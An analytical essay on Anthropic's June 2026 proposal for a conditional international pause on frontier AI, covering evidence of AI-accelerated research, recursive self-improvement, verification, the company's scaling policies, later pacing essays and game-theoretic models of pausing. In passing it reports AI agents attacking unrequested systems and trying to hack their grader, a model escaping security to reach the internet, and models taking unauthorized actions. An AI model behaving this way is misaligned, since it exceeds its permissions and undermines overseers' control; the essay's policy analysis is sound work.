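# Anthropic's June 2026 proposal for an international pause on frontier AI: how such a mechanism would have to work

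## The June 2026 documents and the evidence behind them

Anthropic, the American AI company that develops the Claude models, is one of a small group of frontier developers, the companies able to build the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Its main American rivals are OpenAI, Google, xAI and Meta. In June 2026 Anthropic published three documents on how fast AI was advancing and what developers and governments should do about it. One of them proposed an international pause on frontier AI development, on condition that rivals stop too.

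That document, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, came out on 4 June. Marina Favaro, who leads the Anthropic Institute, a research body inside the company, wrote it with Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Most of it describes how much of Anthropic's own work Claude now does, and the pause takes up a few paragraphs near the end. Clark said in an interview for Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* that the company published it because it wanted lawmakers to know the idea before they began hearing about it in earnest.

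Six days later, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a long essay calling for binding regulation of frontier AI. Alongside it, Anthropic (2026) released its Advanced AI Framework, a legislative proposal that would let governments block or deter the deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks. The framework is mostly about the release of finished models in the United States, while the 4 June essay is about halting development in several countries at once.

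### Training, deployment and self-improvement

A model such as Claude consists of a very large set of numbers, its weights, which determine its output for a given input. A training run is the computation that sets those numbers. In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage, the model predicts the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, and the training program adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. Later stages train it to follow instructions and carry out tasks. All of this takes computing power, or compute, from thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. Engineers measure the total in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, and a large run uses 10²⁵ or more. Developers spend so heavily on compute because of the scaling laws, which, in Amodei's account, describe how general cognitive ability rises predictably with computing power.

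Deployment means putting a model into use, either externally, for customers, or internally, for the developer's own staff. Internal use may come first. For example, Anthropic's researchers were working with a model called Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026, a month before the company announced it.

Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably do what its developers and users intend. Nobody has a complete method for it, which is why people worry about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own more capable successors. The process is "full" when no human is needed. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, traces the idea to I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a sufficiently advanced machine could improve its own design and quickly surpass human intelligence. If today's models have small alignment faults and those models build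 the next ones, the faults could compound with each generation while people understand less and less of the process. Favaro and Clark wrote that full recursive self-improvement had not arrived and was not inevitable, but that it "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for".

### The evidence in the essay

Some of their evidence is public. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete 50% of the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. In March 2024 the figure for Claude Opus 3 was about four minutes. It was an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. The essay puts the doubling time at roughly four months, down from seven, though these three figures alone give a doubling time closer to three months. Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, and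 METR was running out of tasks long enough to test it.

These estimates depend a good deal on statistical choices. In a post on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) reported that most reasonable alternatives would lower the recent 50% figures, though they often raise the stricter 80% ones. A figure like "twelve hours" is therefore too uncertain to quote as a fact about a model. The trend is less affected, since no plausible correction would reduce twelve hours to four minutes.

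The most widely repeated figures came from Anthropic itself. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from the low single digits before the coding agent Claude Code was released in preview in February 2025. Anthropic thinks 80% is an underestimate, because the remainder includes auto-generated files that humans didn't write either. Its executives had been quoting 90% for a while, and outsiders had already argued over that figure. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* examined a conversation in which Amodei made the claim and found that, when pressed, he had narrowed it to "many teams".

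The typical engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Favaro and Clark called this figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. They did not estimate the size of the overstatement.

Thomas Kwa of METR estimated how much an eightfold increase in code output raises a researcher's total output, in a note that gives his own opinion and with which some of his colleagues disagree. Kwa (2026) started from a standard economic model. If researchers spend a share β of their time on coding, and their code output rises by a factor M while AI doesn't help with anything else, their total output rises by a factor U = M^β. With half their time spent on coding, that is 8^0.5, or about 2.8. The result hardly changes with how easily extra code can substitute for the other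 parts of the job, because eight happens to be close to e². But in an earlier METR trial, developers who could use AI wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines for comparable tasks. Adjusting for that, and for AI helping least with the code that matters most, reduces the gain to about two. Some of the new code may also be code that nobody would have written by hand. Kwa settled on roughly 2.5 times as much output per researcher.

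Even that describes only researchers' productivity, and the pace of AI progress also depends on compute. In April 2026 Anthropic had written that AI's contribution was "well short" of doubling the overall pace of its progress. Kwa sees no contradiction, because on one rough formula for combining labour and compute, making researchers 2.8 times as productive speeds up overall progress by a factor of about 1.8.

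In March, Anthropic also polled 130 people from its research teams. Their median estimate was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could with no AI. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. There is good reason to discount such estimates, because developers in METR's trial believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by about as much.

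Epoch AI, a research group, studied the public code repository of OpenAI's Codex using a better measure, one that relies on neither line counts nor self-assessments. It had three frontier models estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce each merged change. In a small but growing share of cases, one contributor's changes from a single day would have taken such an engineer an estimated 24 hours or more. The acceleration therefore appears at a second company and under a measure that does not reward wordy code, although the estimates came from AI models.

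Writing code is only part of building a model, and the rest of Anthropic's evidence concerns research. With every new release, Anthropic gives Claude a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing a fixed set of checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3x in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4x, so on this task Claude went from roughly human level to far beyond it in under a year. Because the task is fixed, the test allows a fair comparison between models and with a human. The result does not mean that Anthropic can train its real models 52 times faster, as the company cautions in a footnote to the essay, because the size of the gain depends on how inefficient the starting code is.

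In another experiment, humans chose the problem and the scoring and left the rest to a team of Claude agents. The agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how far they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using roughly $18,000 of compute. Their method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

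Both tests give Claude a goal, and choosing goals is the part of research that people still do better. The essay also offers evidence on judgement, though it is easy to misread. From real sessions in early 2026 in which a researcher was working with Claude on an open-ended problem, Anthropic picked 129 moments where the researcher had taken a detour. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked each for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model or the human had the better idea. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64%.

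But the human is known to have chosen badly at these moments, so beating that choice about half the time is not impressive. As a check, the company ran the same test on 127 moments where the human's move had been strong, and the models won only about 20% of the time. If we crudely assume that every decision in a research project is one kind or the other, a model with win rates of 64% and 20% would outdo the human overall only if more than two-thirds of the human's decisions were bad. The rise from 51% to 64% is still evidence that judgement improves from one model to the next, because the moments stayed the same while the models changed, but it doesn't show that models had overtaken the people directing them.

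### Three futures

Favaro and Clark drew three scenarios from this evidence. In the first, the trend stalls, perhaps because more data and compute don't produce the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one, or because chips and electricity run short. They included this scenario "for completeness" and thought it unlikely, since nothing they could measure had yet levelled off.

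In the second, AI does most of the work of AI development while people still set directions and judge results, and the gains compound. They thought the evidence pointed to this outcome. They expected friction from what computer scientists call Amdahl's law, the principle that the slow part of a process limits the speed of the whole. If half of a job becomes instantaneous and the other half takes as long as before, the whole job goes only twice as fast. Anthropic had already run into this, with Claude producing code faster than people could review it.

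The third scenario is full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their successors, only compute limits the pace, and people mostly oversee and verify. Favaro and Clark were least certain about alignment in this scenario. Models might solve the problem themselves, or be wise enough to halt if they could not, but small misalignments might also build up until people lost control. The proposal for a pause is largely about this scenario, which Favaro and Clark called plausible but did not call the most likely.

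### What the sceptics dispute

The critics quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* did not challenge the figures. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, disputed the conclusions drawn from them. He said that more AI-written code falls short of "a great leap", though it shows that the technology is helpful. He also doubted that Anthropic wanted to slow down at all. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, wrote that the big AI companies were all jumping on a "hype train". Anthropic did not answer the magazine's questions about whether it had overstated what its systems can do.

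They could point to the timing. On 1 June, three days before the essay, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially filed a draft prospectus for a stock market flotation. *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026), published in Fortune, reported that the company had just become the most valuable AI developer, at $965 billion. The timing is a fair reason to check the numbers closely, but it doesn't make any of them wrong. Several of the details above that make the numbers less impressive come from the essay's own footnotes.

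Other critics disputed the mechanism. Matthew Barnett, co-founder of the AI start-up Mechanize, pointed to "data and compute bottlenecks", as *RSI Is the New AGI* reports. An opinion piece in Techzine argued that humans still make the most important improvements in AI.

Favaro and Clark had conceded much of this in advance, in a passage headed "What if we're wrong?". They granted that choosing problems may be the part that matters, and that it is "genuinely unclear" whether today's training methods could ever produce that skill. They answered that breakthroughs come years apart, and that most progress in between consists of scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude now does very well. They concluded that even if Claude never acquires good research taste, it would speed up progress considerably. That is a decent argument for the second future. For the third, they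 have only the 129 moments and an analogy to skills that models once lacked and later acquired, such as explaining why a joke is funny.

### The figures since June

Anthropic's public prospectus, filed in October 2026, gave higher figures than the June documents. It put Claude's share of the company's code contributions in September at over 90%, and average daily code per engineer in the third quarter at more than 45 times the 2024 level. Montoro (2026) pointed out in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* that the prospectus does not define a "contribution", so the 90% may not count the same thing as the 80% of merged lines in May. Likewise, the rise from 8 to 45 times in a single quarter may not compare the same measure. Under Kwa's formula, 45 times as much code would mean 6.7 times the output per researcher, but his result was robust only for values near eight,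 and code that nobody has time to read is likely to be even wordier.

ABC Color's *Claude ya realiza el 26 % del trabajo para crear nuevos modelos* (2026) reports that by September Claude was doing 26% of the work of developing Anthropic's new models, up from nothing in February. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) read the prospectus closely and concluded that "closing the loop", Anthropic's phrase for each Claude helping to build the next, was now the core of the company's business plan.

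An amended version of 2 November went further. *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (Europa Press, 2026) reports that the company told investors it might be about to reach what its own safety policy defines as dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI, given its expectations for future models. It said it might recognise a sharp acceleration only after the fact, because the data it uses to judge the pace arrive late. It also said it did not expect that it could safely let Claude build successive frontier models without meaningful human oversight, even if that became technically possible.

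## What the proposal asks for and what Anthropic has promised

Anthropic's proposal for a pause consists of five paragraphs at the end of *When AI builds itself*, under the heading "What should we do?". Whether the company has kept its promises since June depends on the exact wording of those paragraphs.

### The text of the proposal

Favaro and Clark thought that slowing AI down would probably be good if anyone could do it effectively, but that a slowdown might leave everyone less safe if it only let the least careful developers catch up. They wrote that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development".

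An international pause would be an option to prepare in advance and perhaps never use. Nobody has that option today, because a developer can stop its own work but can't make others stop or reliably tell whether they have. Favaro and Clark said the Anthropic Institute would do research with other groups and help build the systems a credible pause would need.

The stated purpose is to let "societal structures and alignment research" keep up with the technology. Researchers could propose tests of whether alignment had caught up, and a pause might end when models passed them. But "societal structures" could mean laws, courts, schools or the labour market, and a pause that waited for all of those would have no clear end point. Favaro and Clark did not say which of the two goals matters more, or how much progress either would require.

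Favaro and Clark said that several well-resourced developers at or near the frontier, in several countries, must all agree to stop under the same conditions. They named no countries, but it is hard to see how the list could leave out China, whose models are the closest to the American ones. The parties to the agreement would be companies. Favaro and Clark wrote that governments face hard decisions under competitive pressure and that policymakers should be invited to discussions, but they gave neither a role in running the pause. That is a strange omission, because a company in California has no means of inspecting a company in Beijing.

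Each participant must also be able to verify that the others have stopped and are not secretly using the pause to get ahead. Favaro and Clark distinguished this from the lower standard of detectability, which requires only that someone can notice a forbidden activity. They thought even detectability would be much harder to achieve for AI than for other technologies. A training run is easier to hide than a missile silo, its inputs have many innocent uses, and whoever cheats could take the lead. They cited the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 as evidence that verification can work. Under that treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's missile sites. But such regimes took decades to build, and Favaro and Clark did not think there was that much time.

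Finally, they wrote that a credible pause has to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates", but they did not specify any of these themselves.

| Element | What Favaro and Clark specified | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Several well-resourced developers at or near the frontier, in several countries | Which ones, and whether one refusal frees the rest |
| Action | Slowing down or stopping temporarily | Which activities count as frontier development |
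| Purpose | Time for alignment research and societal structures to keep up | How much progress would be enough |
| Terms | The same conditions for everyone | The conditions themselves |
| Proof | Each participant can verify that the others have stopped | The method, and how much certainty is enough |
| Start | Nothing | The trigger |
| End | Only that the pause is temporary | What lifts it |
| Disputes | Nothing | Who adjudicates |
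| Cheating | Nothing | What happens to a participant that breaks the agreement |

Favaro and Clark did not list several of the gaps in the right-hand column. The most serious of these is probably the second, because a developer that stops pretraining but keeps its researchers and their AI agents at work has stopped little of its development. Anthropic's own conduct in November was an example.

### What Anthropic did not ask for

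Anthropic did not call for an immediate halt. In the essay, Favaro and Clark considered a pause by a single company, the only kind available in June, and set it aside. They wrote that it was "achievable immediately" but would mainly change who was in front, without starting the wider deliberation they thought was missing.

The idea that governments should be able to block AI models comes from the proposals of 10 June, not from the pause proposal. Amodei modeled those proposals on the US Federal Aviation Administration, and the blocking power applies to deployment. Under the framework that accompanied his essay, a developer barred from releasing one model could still begin training the next, unless some other power prevented it.

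Among Anthropic's other statements in June, the one that came closest to going further was a passage in which Amodei imagined a time, "perhaps relatively soon", when the most powerful systems would look less like aeroplanes and more like weaponisable nuclear material. He said governments might then need "more aggressive regulatory measures", which Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported the same day. But he did not name any such measure, his only example was severe biological risk, and he warned against getting ahead of events. In a footnote, he cited the 4 June essay for its data on self-improvement but did not mention the pause.

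Amodei's foreign policy is also in tension with the pause. He wanted democracies to form a coalition that would share advanced chips among its members and withhold them from adversaries, to "contain and outcompete" repressive regimes. He hoped the whole world would eventually join, but until then, a country from which the coalition is trying to withhold chips would be a difficult partner for a pause on equal terms.

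So the 4 June essay was the furthest that Anthropic went that month. Favaro and Clark wrote it as "we", for the company. Amodei is not listed as an author or among the people thanked for feedback. His absence doesn't show that he disagreed with the essay, but it is relevant to what he wrote later.

### The conditional promise

Anthropic made its own commitment in one sentence. It wrote that if the right kind of verification systems existed, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", as long as other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

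The sentence contains two conditions, and neither was met in June, when the verification systems did not exist and nobody else had agreed to stop. The promise therefore did not require Anthropic to do anything when it was made. Such conditions are reasonable, since parties to arms control agreements also promise restraint only if the other side shows it. The wording is a bigger problem. Anthropic wrote "we expect that we would" rather than "we will", so if the conditions were met and it carried on, it would have made a wrong forecast but would not have broken a promise. The phrase "slow down or temporarily pause" also allows Anthropic to slow down without pausing.

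The words "also did so" raise another problem. Suppose five developers each promise to stop if the other four stop. They could all keep racing for years without breaking a promise, because the condition would never be met, or they could all stop tomorrow and still keep their promises. To move from racing to stopping, they need an agreed signal, or trigger, for stopping together, and Anthropic did not specify one.

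With no adjudicator, Anthropic itself would judge whether the condition has been met. It would decide which rivals count as "near the frontier", whether they have stopped, and whether the evidence is good enough. A company that wanted to continue could usually find at least one rival to doubt.

A critic might still grant that the promise has some value if a rival could test it. Any government or company that wants to know how serious Anthropic is could do so by offering to meet the condition and seeing how Anthropic responds.

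### What the company promised before

Anthropic used to promise more than this. In September 2023 it published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic 2023), a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely modeled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level set out the security and safeguards needed for models with certain dangerous capabilities. Anthropic wrote that "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them outran its ability to meet the safety requirements. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies, the company called this commitment perhaps the most notable part of the policy and said that it was adopting the policy "unilaterally".

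Under the commitment, Anthropic would test a model for dangerous capabilities every three months and each time its "effective compute", which counts better training methods as extra computing power, grew fourfold. It designed the tests to trigger early, aiming for a sixfold margin before the real danger point. If a model triggered a test and the safeguards for the next level weren't ready, Anthropic would stop training. It could resume once it had defined the next level and put that level's containment measures in place, or had established that the test was too cautious. If a model had already passed the danger point, the company would lock down the weights at once and consider deleting them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and to keep supplying existing models to its partners during one.

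In 2023 Anthropic specified three things that Favaro and Clark left unspecified in 2026. A test result would trigger a pause, a finished set of safeguards would lift it, and Anthropic's own management and board would decide whether those conditions had been met. These terms are much easier to set for one company that judges its own case.

The 2023 commitment did not depend on what rivals did. Anthropic said in a footnote that a dangerous model of its own would not be acceptable just because other companies had dangerous models. The one exception was an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic might then loosen its restrictions substantially, after consulting governments. Ordinary commercial competition falls far short of that standard.

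According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the main elements of Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy carried over into every version up to 2.2. Anthropic then rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the more ambitious recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", because if careful developers stop while others go on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. The company acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", as quoted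 in gu-log's *Anthropic Tears Up Its Own Safety Promise* (2026).

Version 3.0 also introduced what Anthropic calls "competitor-contingent commitments". The company would follow the industry-wide recommendations where it could be confident that other relevant developers were doing so too. The June promise similarly makes pausing conditional on other developers pausing.

Mowshowitz examined these commitments in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He found that Anthropic promises to make a strong argument for safety only when it is in the lead. When rivals have strong safeguards, it promises to match them. He found no commitment for the situation he considered most likely, in which a close rival has weaker safeguards. He also pointed out that the policy no longer includes preparations for a pause, and that Anthropic now decides whether its own argument for safety is strong enough. The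 one internal check is that the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold Anthropic to its mission, must both approve some decisions to go ahead. This applies when the company's case relies heavily on its model adding little to the risk that others already pose.

Amodei defended this sort of flexibility in June. He wrote that a company that fixes a rigid list of requirements in advance is likely to spend 95% of its compliance effort on requirements that turn out to matter very little, while some of the biggest risks are missing from the list. This is a good argument for revising the tests that trigger a pause, but a much weaker one for dropping the promise to pause. In the LessWrong discussion *responsible scaling policy v3*, a commenter called the change from an unconditional policy to a conditional one "massive", and argued that if Anthropic had always meant its commitment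 to depend on its rivals, it could have said so. The 2023 footnote about other companies' models supports the commenter.

In April, Anthropic (2026) issued version 3.1 of the policy, which clarified that the company remains free to pause development whenever it sees fit, even if the policy doesn't require it to. Pausing had thus changed from a requirement in 2023 to an option by the spring of 2026. The June essay added that Anthropic expects to pause if others do too.

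### From pausing to pacing

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) set out a different plan, arguing that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models. Two things had convinced Amodei. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that was grading their work. The damage was minimal, but he feared that within six to twelve months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

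His plan has three steps. First, each frontier company gives embedded evaluators, outside assessors with nearly the same access as employees, the means to check its safety practices. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments because some of this coordination is legally difficult. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible". Anthropic committed to taking the first step alone and immediately.

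Amodei said explicitly that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He had seen little sense in a pause in 2023, when others first called for one, because the models of the time were too weak to deceive or manipulate anyone to a significant degree, which left alignment researchers little to study. Today's models provide plenty of useful evidence, and he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This explains the purpose of a pause more fully than the June essay did, though it covers alignment far better than it covers "societal structures".

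The September plan requires less restraint than the June proposal, but from more people, and it starts sooner. Anthropic's June promise took effect only if developers in several countries stopped together, which in practice gave China a veto. The second step of the September plan needs only companies in democracies to take part. In exchange, the plan calls for slower progress rather than a possible stop. Verification matters as much as it did in June, since Amodei called embedded evaluators the key step for making any commitment on pacing verifiable.

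### The November delay

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he continued to think "stopping or pausing AI development is both infeasible and undesirable". This statement is the hardest to reconcile with the June proposal. He gave three reasons for his view: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes it can be built safely. He added in brackets that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". In the next sentence, he said he was convinced that the field had to slow down enough to get through this period safely.

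The same essay contains a proposal that closely resembles a pause. Amodei wanted a law under which the US government could block internal training and internal deployment as well as commercial releases, which goes beyond what he had asked for in June. He discussed two ways of setting the pace. One was to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. The other was to block models that reach certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security", as quoted by Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei preferred the second, because it rewards companies for making their models safer, and that he suggested a federal centre for AI standards could decide when a pause was warranted.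 This supplies, in outline, a trigger, a condition for lifting the pause and an adjudicator, but only for one country.

Amodei also described two holds already in place at Anthropic, which some of the coverage confused. Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment. It may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by then. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect attempts to misuse a model, reach a higher standard. Eadicicco (2026) reported the release pause for CNN in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The release pause has no announced end date, although Johnson's headline applied the six weeks to it. The company had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier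 model while it strengthened its monitoring.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that in recent months Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff, mostly from teams that build and run its models, to work indefinitely on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. It will also test a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model in research to improve later ones.

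Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the pretraining delay would push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thought his group's model was underestimating slightly. Both claims can be true, because a company that starts a large training run six weeks late could lose customers without much effect on when dangerous AI arrives, if research carries on in the meantime. Lifland's numbers come from a speculative model of AI progress, so the exact count of days is unreliable, but his reason for expecting a small effect, that Anthropic delayed one activity and continued the rest, seems right to me.

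Nolan reports that the shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement. This suggests that investors did not see the delay as a serious loss, although a single day's movement can have many causes.

Some people doubted that there was a real delay. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, posted the key paragraph on LessWrong, where one commenter wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that if the company were using such a public statement as cover for racing ahead, an insider would blow the whistle. Neither had any evidence, and outsiders can't settle the matter, which helps explain why the June essay put so much weight on verification. As a third commenter argued, the staff moves are better evidence that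 Anthropic is giving something up. Taking more than 100 people off model-building teams is not routine, as a gap in the training schedule might be.

None of this was what Anthropic had promised in June. It slowed down a little, although its condition had not been met. Its rivals had not agreed to stop, and there was no system for checking them. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) recounts that OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around its security and reached the internet. But that delay was OpenAI's response to its own problem.

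The delay looks much more like a measure from the 2023 policy. Anthropic decided that its security and alignment were below the standard the next model required, and held back training until they improve. But in 2023 it had written down the tests beforehand. In November Amodei announced the higher standard and the delay together, and in January the company alone will decide whether it has met the standard.

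### Whether the June position survives

The case that Anthropic has abandoned its June position rests on Amodei's description of a pause as "infeasible" and "undesirable". If it is both, it is hard to see how having the option can be good for the world. His main reason, a fear that authoritarian states would build AI first, is also odd because it applies only to a pause by democracies alone. Under the pause that Favaro and Clark described, authoritarian states would have stopped too, and other parties would have checked that they had. Perhaps he thinks an international pause is unachievable, which would explain "infeasible" but not "undesirable". Lifland, who wants an early pause in AI research followed by negotiations with China, noted how little Amodei says about international coordination.

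The word "continue" implies that Amodei held this view in June. Anthropic's earlier plans offer some support for that. The safety roadmap it published with version 3.0 in February, which Mowshowitz quotes, aimed at industry-wide safety without slowing AI development in democracies relative to autocracies.

However, Favaro and Clark wrote "slow or temporarily pause", and Anthropic has slowed. It has also let outside evaluators in, which is a start on verification, and asked for a law that would bind its American rivals too. Amodei's remark that "we would stop" if he came to believe AI could not be built safely is stronger than the June promise in one respect, because it doesn't depend on what anyone else does. But it would take effect only if Anthropic stopped believing that AI can be built safely, which its whole strategy assumes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier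 Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that careful work can make the risks very small.

I find neither reading quite right. The report's evidence favours a third, that Anthropic has narrowed its position. It still aims to slow down and still insists on proof, but it no longer treats stopping as a goal. An agreement among developers in several countries, once the core of the proposal, is now the last and least certain of three steps. Anthropic has also added support for government power over training inside the United States. The two texts could be reconciled if in November Amodei meant a general and lengthy halt, while the June option covers short and partial ones, but he did not draw that distinction in the sentence. A government that wants to negotiate an international pause can expect Anthropic's help with evaluators and domestic law, but it should not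 expect the company's chief executive to argue for the pause itself.

### The promised conversations

Favaro and Clark ended with an unconditional promise that, over the following months, Anthropic would organise conversations among policymakers, researchers, civil society and other AI companies about the questions they had raised, and would publish the results.

Six months later, no account of such conversations appears to have been published, though they may have taken place in private. The Anthropic Institute does not appear to have published a design for verifying a pause either. The visible progress has come from elsewhere. In his November essay, Amodei pointed to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which encourages companies across the industry to take steps similar to Anthropic's on embedded evaluators. He also praised the American government for setting up a hotline with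 China for reporting AI incidents. Both would help anyone running a pause, but neither would let a developer in one country check that a developer in another had stopped training.

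## Deciding whether to slow down alone

Any developer can stop its own work without an international agreement. Anthropic considered this in June and concluded that pausing alone would accomplish little. Since then, Anthropic and OpenAI have each halted parts of their work on their own, so there is now some experience to compare with that argument.

### Anthropic's argument, step by step

The argument takes up a few sentences of the June essay and leaves some steps unstated. Written out in full, it goes like this:

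1. A developer at the frontier stops, and its rivals carry on.
2. The rivals overtake it, so the pause changes who leads.
3. The new leader may be less careful than the old one.
4. The pause does not start the wider deliberation that Anthropic thinks is missing, so nothing else improves in the meantime.
5. A less careful developer is now building the most capable AI, and everyone may be less safe than if nobody had stopped.

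The conclusion depends on three premises. Rivals have to be close enough behind to take the lead during the pause. They also have to be less careful than the developer that stops, because otherwise the change of leader would lose that developer money without harming the public. Finally, safety has to depend largely on who leads, rather than on how many companies are racing or how fast the field moves.

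Few people dispute that the rivals are close, at least among the American companies, but it is harder to establish that they are less careful. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. But very few of those programmes could overtake a frontier developer, and among the companies that could, it is unclear which are more careful. When OpenAI announced a pause in August, Anthropic said that its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Less than two weeks later, Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic had also halted parts of its work and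 had since resumed most of it. Its incidents involved models running without their normal cyber safeguards as part of a test, and in one case an outside evaluator had left internet access open by mistake. So the incidents don't show that Anthropic is as careless as anyone else, but they make it harder to assume that it is more careful.

The premise about who leads depends on who suffers when something goes wrong. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) describes a race in which each team decides at every step whether to follow safety precautions. The chance of disaster rises with the number of precautions the winner has skipped, and if one happens, the teams that took risks lose all their benefits. If real AI accidents were like that, a careful company could stop work and let its reckless rivals ruin themselves.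 But Anthropic's argument is about a disaster that would harm everyone, such as losing control of a very capable model.

### Two developers, two games

A simple game shows why the same two developers might settle into a pause or never manage one. Each developer chooses to pause or continue, then gets a score for how good it considers the outcome overall. Each gets 4 if both pause and 2 if both continue. If only one pauses, it gets 1 and the other gets T.

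| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 1, B gets T |
| **A continues** | A gets T, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Suppose T is 3. If A expects B to pause, A should pause too, because pausing yields 4 and continuing yields 3. If A expects B to continue, A should continue, because continuing yields 2 and pausing yields 1. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Both pausing together and continuing together are stable, and which one happens depends on whether the two sides trust each other. If A thinks B will pause with probability q, pausing is worth 4q + (1 − q) to A and continuing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), so pausing is better whenever q is above one half. No punishment is needed if each side has good reason to believe that the other is more likely than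 not to pause.

Now suppose T is 5. Continuing is better for A whatever B does, because 5 is more than 4 and 2 is more than 1, and the same is true for B. So both continue and get 2, although both would prefer the 4 they would get if both paused. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon of RAND put in the title of their 2025 report on the race to artificial general intelligence. Trust doesn't help, because a developer that is certain its rival will pause still gains by continuing.

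An agreement can help by penalizing a developer that continues. If the penalty is F and inspectors catch the developer with probability p, cheating on a paused rival yields 5 − pF on average, which is less than 4 only if pF is greater than 1. The penalty therefore has to exceed 2 if the chance of detection is 50%, and 10 if the chance is 10%. A penalty of 10 is twice the largest payoff in the game.

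The other side can punish cheating by restarting its own work, so the penalty need not be a fine. Suppose that in a planned twelve-month pause, a side that cheats gains 1 unit for each month it goes unnoticed, then loses 2 for each remaining month because both sides are racing again. Cheating then brings no net gain if the other side notices within eight months. But this deterrent works only if the months of secret work bring no lasting advantage, and with AI they might.

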